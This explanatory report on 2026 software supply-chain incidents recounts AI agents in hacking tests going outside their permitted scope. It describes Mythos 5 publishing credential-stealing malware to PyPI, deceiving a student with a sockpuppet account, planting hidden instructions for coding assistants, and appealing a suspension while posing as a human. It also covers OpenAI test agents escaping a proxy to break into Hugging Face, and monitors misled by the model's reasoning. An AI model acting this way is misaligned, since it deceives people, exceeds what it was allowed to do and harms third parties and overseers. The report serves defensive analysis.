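The package was called mlflow-ui. The journalist Hakan (2026) confirmed the name in *Edition 14* after a tip from someone investigating the incident. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026) records three versions, which falsely claimed to come from MLflow, a popular machine-learning project. During installation the package collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords, and sent them out. It then downloaded a second program that searched for databases and the credentials to open them.

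PyPI's public log, which Hakan retrieved, shows that the project was created at 11:27 UTC on 18 July and quarantined within 18 minutes. The log is better evidence than Anthropic's statement that the package was available for roughly an hour. It is unclear who caught the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing it automatically, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the malware and warning about it. Both could be right, since outside reports can trigger an automatic quarantine on PyPI.

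### Did the model think the internet was simulated?

Investigators had no model logs for hackerbot-claw, but Anthropic published the 1,022-page Mythos 5 transcript. Early in the transcript, the model considered whether it was attacking a real registry. At action 81, PyPI's bot protection led it to write that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

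It had poor reasons for believing the environment was staged. It did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its secure connections, although they were genuine, and it took the year 2026 on the system clocks as proof. When scanners began installing the package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

In July Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. It now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

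Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions, without the rest of the session, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. During the session, the original model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the copies were asked directly.

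In a second, more convincing experiment, Anthropic restarted the session just before the model committed to its plan and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Suspecting that the target was real therefore did little to stop the model.

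When Anthropic edited the session to add a line saying plainly that the server was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently in an edited session than in a real one. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers those results inconclusive.

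Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that no human attacker was involved at any step. Nobody told the model to use PyPI or attack the security company, so this is a much clearer case than hackerbot-claw of an AI agent choosing its own steps. But people had given it a hacking task, switched off its usual safeguards and left it connected to the internet.

### A scanner that held real credentials

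Anthropic first reported that 15 real systems had run the package. In September it added that it believes all 15 belonged to security companies testing new packages. Few other people had reason to install mlflow-ui. Hakan found 19 downloads that day through pip, Python's standard installer, compared with 778,243 downloads of the real mlflow package.

These figures show why scanners are an easy target. An attacker who wants to reach developers has to imitate or take over a package they use, but scanners install new packages whether or not anyone wants them. Mythos 5 had not targeted scanners. One of the 15 systems exposed its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

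Sharma recommends screening new packages before they reach a company's developers and build servers. This is sensible for most companies, but a malware scanner has to examine new packages. For scanners, Sharma describes three rules that StepSecurity follows. It runs each package in a new environment, then destroys the environment. It keeps no useful credentials there, and it records every network connection, process and file the package touches.

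Keeping credentials out of the test environment matters most against malware like mlflow-ui. Destroying the environment after each test stops malware from surviving until the next one, but mlflow-ui could steal what it needed in one run. Recording its connections documents the theft but may not prevent it. A scanner could block all outside connections, but then mlflow-ui couldn't download its second program, and the scanner would miss much of the attack. If the environment contains nothing worth stealing, the scanner can let the malware run freely.

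The test machine also has to be separated from the rest of the company's network. According to OSV, mlflow-ui looked for databases it could reach and tried to guess their passwords, so removing stored passwords would not have been enough if it could reach a poorly protected database. Another machine can collect the scanner's results from outside, so the test machine does not need a password for the company's database.

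Quarantining the package did not secure the stolen credentials. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July, six days after the package appeared. On 27 July it notified the three organizations its models had broken into. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins, but Anthropic does not say whether the scanner's owner was one of them. Mythos 5 was also preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

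### Junk packages

Moderators must also handle packages that are useless rather than dangerous. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 npm packages that people had published to collect cryptocurrency from tea.xyz, a scheme meant to reward open-source developers. The packages did not contain ordinary malware, but there were about as many of them as npm normally receives in five days.

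A person would need 2,500 hours to check them all at one minute per package, but moderators can remove many at once when the packages share a publisher or a template. An attacker who varies the packages makes this harder and can hide a few malicious ones among them.

A registry can also suspend all new accounts and projects, as PyPI did for about ten hours in March 2024 during a wave of malicious uploads. This worked as an emergency measure, but it also shut out every honest new user.

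### Dormant accounts

An attacker can avoid the checks on new accounts by stealing an old one. On 18 and 19 July 2026, the same weekend as the mlflow-ui incident, someone took over at least two accounts that had been inactive since 2019 on RubyGems, Ruby's package registry. Wiz found that the attacker published a malicious package called git_credential_manager and then made it a dependency of dendreo, an existing package, so anyone who installed the new version of dendreo would also get the malware.

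The attacker released four versions of git_credential_manager in nine hours. By the last version, the malware started as soon as a program loaded the package. It checked for about 30 settings typical of build servers and avoided machines that had them, because it was meant for developers' laptops. This could also hide it from a scanner that tests packages on a build server.

Old accounts are attractive to attackers because they have a history and their owners may no longer read the registry's emails. A registry could ask users to reconfirm their identity before publishing from an account that has been inactive for several years. This would slightly inconvenience genuine maintainers, but an attacker who had also taken over the owner's email might still pass.

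### Text written for AI scanners

Some scanners now use language models to decide whether a package is malicious, and attackers have begun to include text meant to influence them. In late 2025 the security company Koi Security described an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking tool and stole environment variables. Its code contained an unused sentence telling the reader to disregard prior knowledge and accept the code as legitimate. The package had at least 17,000 downloads, but this does not show that the sentence worked, because an earlier version had already been identified as malicious in February 2024 and npm had left the package up.

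A more careful attacker would give the model a believable explanation instead of an order. Misleading comments of this kind fooled AI reviewers in Cloudflare's tests. Anthropic saw a similar failure when it tested whether its monitoring would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. Monitors that read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed the incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 had not been writing to deceive a monitor.

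Running the package helps because a comment cannot change which files a program opens or where it sends data. But if a language model then interprets the record of this behavior, the scanner also has to keep explanations in the package from influencing the verdict.

### From detection to removal

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. It is unclear how they got the right to publish, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). As with LiteLLM, the malware ran every time Python started. Pip runs on Python, so using it to uninstall the package would have run the malware again.

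According to StepSecurity times cited in Cornelißen (2026), *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, the first version appeared at 20:35 UTC and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. The attacker could evidently still publish, and uploaded a second version at 21:08, which stayed up until 21:16. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected both versions within three minutes of publication.

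The table compares these times with those in earlier cases. It measures each time from the first malicious upload, but lists the two agent-framework versions in separate rows.

| Package | First known detection or report | Quarantine or removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 69 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | About 3 hours |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 6 minutes | More than 70 minutes |
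| mlflow-ui, July 2026 | Within 18 minutes | Within 18 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | Within 3 minutes | 31 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November 2026 | Within 3 minutes | 8 minutes |

The fastest detection times come from companies that sell scanners. The table also leaves out malware that nobody noticed for a long time, such as the credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI for more than three years. The sample is too small to show that registries are getting faster. But in the TanStack case and the first agent-framework release, most of the delay came after a scanner had flagged the malware.

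The agent-framework package has about 190,000 downloads a month, or 4.4 a minute. At that rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded the malicious versions about 170 times in the 39 minutes they were available. If PyPI had quarantined each version after three minutes, they would have downloaded them about 26 times. These are rough estimates. The actual number of installations is unknown, and some downloads would have come from scanners.

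If a registry automatically quarantined every release that an outside scanner flagged, scanner errors could take legitimate packages offline, and an attacker who could imitate or compromise a scanner might do so deliberately. PyPI reduces this risk by requiring several trusted reports. But the researchers who send those reports may also run scanners, and if a scanner holds real credentials, an attacker who compromises it could use them to send false reports in the researchers' names.

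## The AISI test: an AI agent tries to get malware merged

In late July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package on PyPI, tried to persuade a maintainer to merge malware into an open-source project. This happened during another hacking test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do. The agent hid the malware behind a working bug fix. When a student warned the maintainer, the agent denied the accusation and used a second false account to support its story. The maintainer rejected the change.

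AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August 2026 in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). Reuters (2026) later identified the student and the project, and checked the exchange against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

### 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions

From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two versions of a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Each agent worked without human help on a virtual machine with hacking tools. It had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

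AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the real internet. It also switched off the filters that model providers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. AISI found no sign that the agents tried to attack its own systems.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions on the real internet that went beyond the scope of the test. The table combines AISI's figures with Anthropic's count of affected Mythos 5 runs, from *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

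| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

By this count, 21 per cent of Mythos 5's runs went out of bounds, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the test was not a fair comparison. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's report does not establish that the models were tested under the same conditions. The runs also affected each other. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run in the table used a GitHub token that a Mythos 5 run had left publicly visible, and might have stayed within bounds without it.

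The number of actions is even less informative, because it depends on how AISI divided a chain of connected steps. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, counted seven actions in the most serious run alone, using the technical report's tables.

Some agents also received faulty instructions. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), AISI gave agents on the newer, harder range a prompt written for the older one. The prompt barred access to the network they had to enter first, so an agent that obeyed it could not finish the task. The two most serious Mythos 5 runs both used this prompt.

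### Two coincidences

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub, and searched for that software.

The agent searched for words connected with the range's fictional setting and found a public project with one of them in its name. Activity around that project led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's DNS cache, a record of internet names that machines have recently looked up. The agent wrongly concluded from these two matches that both developers were part of the exercise.

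The second developer maintained myNetwork, a program that scans networks. The agent planned to get a backdoor merged into myNetwork and wait for the developer to release it. It expected a machine inside the range to install the release automatically, which would let the agent take control of that machine. The plan could not have worked, because the project had no connection to the range.

The agent still prepared well. It collected the two developers' email addresses, confirmed that one was in use, and used the dates of past changes to work out when its target was likely to be online.

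The agent also needed a GitHub account. When it tried to register through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, GitHub asked it to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and it failed. It then connected through a different proxy, and GitHub let it register without a CAPTCHA.

### Three payloads in one pull request

The agent opened its pull request as a user called miraholt31, and the bug fix in it worked. The malware was a dropper, a small program that downloads and runs another. It checked whether it was on a build server and did nothing if it was, so the project's automatic tests would not have revealed it. The RubyGems malware of the previous weekend had used a similar check.

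If the maintainer had merged this version, it would have infected anyone who worked on the code. It would also have reached users through the release workflow, which builds myNetwork's installers.

The agent tried three payloads, switching as people exposed them on the project's page. One ran after installation and downloaded another script while making the installation look successful. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the last was much less dangerous to outsiders because it relied on an address that existed only inside the range, so it would have failed anywhere else. This fits AISI's view that the agent was still pursuing the flag and had no wider aim. But the earlier payloads had no such limit, and the agent tried hard to get them released.

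### One student against two accounts

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had no role in myNetwork. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to so that he could improve his CV. He noticed the pull request and posted a warning that it contained "a hidden malware dropper".

The agent replied as miraholt31 that the change was harmless. It rewrote its branch's history to remove the malicious version and said the malware was accidentally left over from private testing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent added a new payload while telling everyone it had fixed the mistake.

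The agent then posted from a second account, lbrandt-dev, posing as "Lena Brandt", an engineer in Germany who used the program. Brandt said she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Miraholt31 thanked her for the independent check. A diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), summarizes the model's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

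The two accounts nearly persuaded Demir, who told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He thought he was dealing with people. He ran suspicious code from the agent in an isolated Docker container and asked Claude to check his conclusion. The result convinced him that he was right, though reports differ on whether he ran the code before his first warning or only after the replies. The maintainer agreed with him and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

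Two users had said the change was safe and one had said it was not, so a maintainer who only counted opinions would have merged it. The maintainer could check Demir's claim, whereas Brandt offered only her word that she had looked.

Demir's test was also riskier than it may have seemed. When he ran the code, the agent briefly gained full control of the container. It explored the container, tried to make its access permanent and watched for GitHub credentials. It found none, and AISI saw no evidence that it escaped the container. If Demir had run the code on his ordinary computer, the agent could have gained access to a real developer's account.

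AISI's report says in one place that a human maintainer caught the malicious code, and also mentions a member of the public who opened it in isolation. The Reuters account suggests the member of the public deserves most of the credit, though the maintainer might have noticed the malware anyway. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

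### Messages to the developers and their coding assistants

While the argument continued on GitHub, the agent tried other ways to get the change merged. Using invented names, it sent the developers five transfers through a legitimate file-transfer service. Two contained malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to merge and release the pull request. The agent aimed to steal the GitHub credentials of any developer who opened the malware, then merge the pull request itself.

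Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, reports that AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files. The agent took some care over these messages. The reader who counted its actions noted that it signed off in Danish when writing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

The agent also opened an issue on myPhotos, another of the maintainer's projects, and hid instructions for coding assistants in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. It addressed Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by name and told them to download and run a script. Demir found this issue too while investigating the pull request. The agent wrote another message, disguised as a bot's, to tell whichever AI system read it next that the pull request was already approved and only needed merging.

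XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, the agent tried to embed instructions that would steer an AI system reviewing its code. In one case it also published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malware, and in another it tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Neither AISI nor Anthropic confirmed any break-in.

### Fifty-three containers and a shared account

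A different Mythos 5 run mainly affected GitHub itself. Chaos Labs reports that the agent created 145 repositories, 33 releases, four organizations and four gists (short standalone files). Some of the repositories contained a malicious Python package.

GitHub's Dependabot processed these repositories automatically. It sometimes has to run a package's setup script, which it does in isolated containers because the code might be hostile. The agent's script ran in at least 53 of these containers. AISI found no evidence that the script escaped or compromised GitHub's underlying systems, so the isolation apparently worked. But the agent had found a way to run code on GitHub's machines without a person accepting any change.

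The agent also put a GitHub token in a public gist so that its malware could communicate with it through GitHub. AISI had kept the runs separate, but all of them could read the public internet. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository to leave each other instructions. One publicly offered to work with any other agent on the same challenge.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also found the token. It used the account, signed up for outside services, and exposed a malicious DNS server on its test machine to the internet. A moderator would have seen a single user, although agents running on two companies' models had controlled the account.

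GitHub suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed, posing as a human. The agent must still have been running then, so GitHub probably acted before AISI's staff knew anything was wrong. Moderators offer appeals because they sometimes suspend honest users by mistake. If an agent can write a plausible appeal for every account it loses, moderators will have to read more appeals and will have less reason to believe them.

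AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. It stopped all the runs within an hour. Its staff then reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, partly by automatic scanning, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people the agents had contacted. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the false personas under its rules on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

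AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, which seems right if harm means a stolen password or an infected user. But the agents took some time from Demir, the maintainer and GitHub's staff, none of whom had agreed to take part. Kernel developers had the same complaint about the "hypocrite commits" study, although its researchers, unlike AISI, had meant to deceive people.

### Unprompted deception, or a badly designed test?

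AISI says the deception emerged as the agent persistently pursued its goal, without anyone asking for it. The institute says it had never seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

Other commentators blame the test's setup for the attacks. Willison found them "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had removed the misuse filters and put no limits on network access. Schneier read the prompts that AISI published and concluded that the models had broken no rules. He thought they had found loopholes in their instructions, as a genie does.

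The prompts give this view some support. AISI told the agents to break into networks, and a reader of Schneier's post quotes a line telling them not to give up if their first approach failed. AISI did not tell them what they were forbidden to do on the internet, according to the technical report as quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The report also calls social engineering "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft". An agent told to act as a capable attacker might reasonably count tricking people among its methods.

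Still, the agents broke at least one rule. XenoSpectrum reports that ten Mythos 5 runs received the faulty prompt, and in seven of them the model tried to attack the network the prompt had put off limits. This did no damage because AISI had built that network as a target, but the model had no way of knowing that the ban was a mistake. The faulty prompt also cannot explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI says some agents took them even with correct instructions.

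AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive strangers. But it had some warning, because shortly before the incident it had reported that every model it tested for cheating (which includes acting outside the scope of a task) had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked.

A publicity stunt is a less plausible explanation for the AISI incident than for the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier, since AISI sells no models and the incident embarrassed it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions that some people suspected a stunt in those earlier cases.

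### Did the agent think the people were real?

How to judge the agent's lies to Demir depends on whether it took him for a character in the exercise, which is not clear from its written reasoning. SC Media reports that the agent seemed at some points to recognise that it was in the real world, and at others to believe it was still inside the test. AISI said in August that it could not be certain what the agent had understood, or when.

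On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation. AISI (2026) looked at how alignment failures had contributed, using simulated copies of the original test so that no real people were at risk. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

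Honest confusion alone is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt, it should have held back when it recognised that somebody would. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, models attacked less often if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

A simulated test is hard to interpret on this question because a model that says its targets are simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues objected that the model's reasons were bad even where its conclusion was true. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were especially pronounced.

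Anthropic did not respond to Reuters in August. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October the company said its model had severely overreached and been dishonest. Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as the PyPI one. Mythos 5 stayed slightly closer to its task this time, since it began with permitted methods.

In other respects the AISI incident was worse, because Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents and tried to conceal what it had done. In September, Anthropic had written that Claude did neither in the PyPI incident and three others, but that assessment did not cover AISI's test. The difference may have arisen because Demir challenged the model during AISI's main run, while nobody challenged it during the PyPI incident.

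### Are newer models safer?

Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models attacked much less. In its September assessment, Anthropic ran a test similar to AISI's accident, giving models a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the models had the same task, these rates are better evidence of how they differ than AISI's counts from July.

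Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test and behaved more cautiously because of it. If they did, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use, where a model has no reason to suspect a test. Even the lower figure would be alarming for an agent with internet access, although it comes from a task designed to tempt the model.

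METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was still due to carry out an independent review of AISI's incident in late October. AISI has stopped giving agents open internet access in this type of test. It is also adding checks that a task can be solved as its designers intended, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events under unusual conditions. The public could not use these models in the same configuration, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But a criminal would have no reason to keep misuse filters on or forbid social engineering. An attacker with access to a comparable model without safeguards would find the test conditions less unusual than a customer would.

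### Thirty-four hours and two and a half years

The agent used several of Jia Tan's methods, such as offering useful work, getting support from fake accounts and explaining away evidence of malware. It had much less time than Jia Tan and no access of its own.

| | xz Utils | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the campaign | 2 years and 5 months | 34.5 hours |
| Useful work | Most of more than 500 patches | One bug fix |
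| Supporting accounts | Several suspected sockpuppets over two years | One sockpuppet within the same discussion |
| Right to merge changes | Yes, after 14 months | No |
| Location of the malware | Test files and release archives | The pull request |
| First public warning | From a user who measured slow logins | From a student who examined the pull request |
| Result | Two backdoored releases | No merge |

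The xz campaign took about 600 times as long. Most of that time went into earning Collin's trust, whereas the agent never earned anyone's trust. Its account was new, and it had to put the malware where any visitor could read it. The packagers had accepted Jia Tan's false fix because it came from the maintainer, but the agent was a stranger whom someone had just accused of spreading malware when it offered its own false fix.

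AISI's test does not show whether an agent would sustain a longer campaign. The main run ended when the agent reached its limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The agent could not spend a year submitting honest patches, and its task gave it no reason to.

An attacker might not need that patience. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches supply-chain attacks, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of attempts to trick maintainers. A person running 100 copies of such an agent could approach 100 projects in a day and a half, and many of those projects would have a single maintainer and nobody like Demir to warn them. Nobody knows how many would merge the change, because AISI's test produced only one serious attempt of this kind. Exposure would also be a small setback for such an attacker. Jia Tan lost an identity that had taken years to build, but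 the agent considered making another account and carrying on after Demir's warning.

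## curl and Hugging Face: responders facing volume and speed

Automation can overload responders without deceiving anyone about a piece of code. In 2026, people using AI tools sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, more than one vulnerability report a day. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The escaped models did much of the damage on a Saturday, two days before Hugging Face's staff cut them off.

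### The end of curl's bug bounty

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who find vulnerabilities. It eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has described what happened next in blog posts such as *The pressure* (2026).

In the early years of curl's bug bounty, the team confirmed more than 15 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 it confirmed less than 5 per cent. Many reports were "AI slop", written by a language model and sent unchecked. Such a report takes a minute to produce, but the maintainers have to search the code to show that the reported flaw does not exist. In January 2026, according to ITPro, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none of these was a vulnerability.

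Stenberg had already tried milder remedies, according to LWN's coverage of a talk he gave. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

The bounty ended on 31 January, and the team moved its reporting from HackerOne, a service for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Reports then fell sharply. Stenberg suspects money had attracted much of the slop, though the move to GitHub may also have discouraged people. Money cannot be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties.

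These reporters were mostly careless or greedy. Stenberg accuses some of bad faith for exaggerating their findings, but he does not suggest that anyone sent reports to hide an attack. No flood of vulnerability reports is publicly known to have been used that way. The spam at Trivy and LiteLLM differed because it buried specific warnings.

### Better reports, and more of them

curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. The reports soon improved. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the confirmed share back at 15 to 16 per cent, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

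At one report a day, that confirmed share would mean about 57 vulnerabilities a year. This fits Stenberg's forecasts, which rose from nearly 50 in April to at least 60 in May. The team would also have to reject about 310 reports a year that are not vulnerabilities, up from roughly 175 in 2025, when the slop was at its height, although more of these reports now identify ordinary bugs worth fixing.

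A valid report also takes more work than a false one. Someone has to verify it, judge its severity, write a patch, identify the affected versions, and publish an advisory. Stenberg has not published an average time per report. In early April he was spending hours a day on reports, according to a comment quoted by Willison, and by late May they took almost all his working time. He usually works about 50 hours a week, so at seven reports a week, each would take at most about seven hours of his time, plus whatever time his colleagues spend. He wrote that he might have to reduce his hours and that he was worried about his teammates.

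In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. AI had helped with all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, and etn.se's *New problem* names the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js among those who agreed. Because so many projects noticed the change, improved AI tools probably explain it better than the end of curl's bounty does.

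curl's developers use AI too. Over eight to ten months, scans with several AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code with it. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms and the fourth was an ordinary bug. AI gave the team many more flaws to fix, but people still had to work out which findings were right.

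### How a small excess becomes a long delay

Suppose the maintainers of the date library can handle ten reports a week and eleven arrive. The backlog grows by only one report a week, but after a year it reaches 52. If the maintainers work through the reports in order, a new one waits more than five weeks.

| Reports arriving each week | Backlog after one year | Wait for a new report |
|---:|---:|---:|
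| 10 | 0 | None |
| 11 | 52 | 5.2 weeks |
| 12 | 104 | 10.4 weeks |
| 20 | 520 | 52 weeks |

The backlog also remains after new reports slow down. If, after the first year, arrivals fell to nine a week, the maintainers would need another year to clear the 52 waiting reports.

The table assumes that reports arrive evenly. In practice they come in bursts, so delays appear even when the maintainers can keep up on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue with random arrivals and handling times, the average time in weeks from a report's arrival to its completion is 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals). With a capacity of ten reports a week, the average time is half a week for eight arrivals, one week for nine, and ten weeks for 9.9.

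Maintainers can deal with urgent reports first, but they have to read a report to know how urgent it is. Stenberg complained that bounty hunters labelled every report critical. A warning about a malicious release can't wait five weeks, or even a day, so it needs a separate channel from the one used for ordinary vulnerability reports.

An attacker could create a backlog on purpose by using AI to find and report real but minor flaws. The maintainers could not dismiss these reports as spam, and it would be almost impossible to prove what the sender intended.

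### Flaws found and flaws fixed

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, about the same share as before, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

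Fixes are much slower to appear. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. This share may understate how quickly maintainers fix flaws, since some reports are recent and the ledger may be missing some fixes.

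Each unfixed flaw is a risk because an attacker with a similar AI tool may find it too. Stenberg expects attackers to benefit while projects catch up, and users to take even longer to install the fixes. The danger has been limited at curl, at least, where as of May 2026 the team had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a known vulnerability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model it never meant to release. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the usual misuse filters. Their machines had no direct internet access and got software through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries for them.

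OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the proxy, a product called Artifactory. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers and broke in to look for them. No person directed the individual steps. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to breached.company, and they shared stolen passwords and advice by leaving messages on the proxy.

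The agents entered by uploading a dataset, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically, much as a build server processes a pull request. The dataset's settings pointed to files on the server itself, so the server returned its own secrets. The agents then ran commands through template injection, the same kind of flaw that hackerbot-claw exploited in GitHub workflows. Within 13 hours they had gone from one worker machine to administrator access on several groups of servers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one stored file had given them 136 keys.

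The agents also used a stolen key to open a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private projects. Opening it started a workflow that contacted an outside address, but nobody merged the pull request. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's published packages and container images were unaltered, and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets of test solutions.

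The table shows when the agents and the two companies acted.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the proxy, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt proxy |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its secrets |
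| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command at Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |

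### Alerts that did not bring people in time

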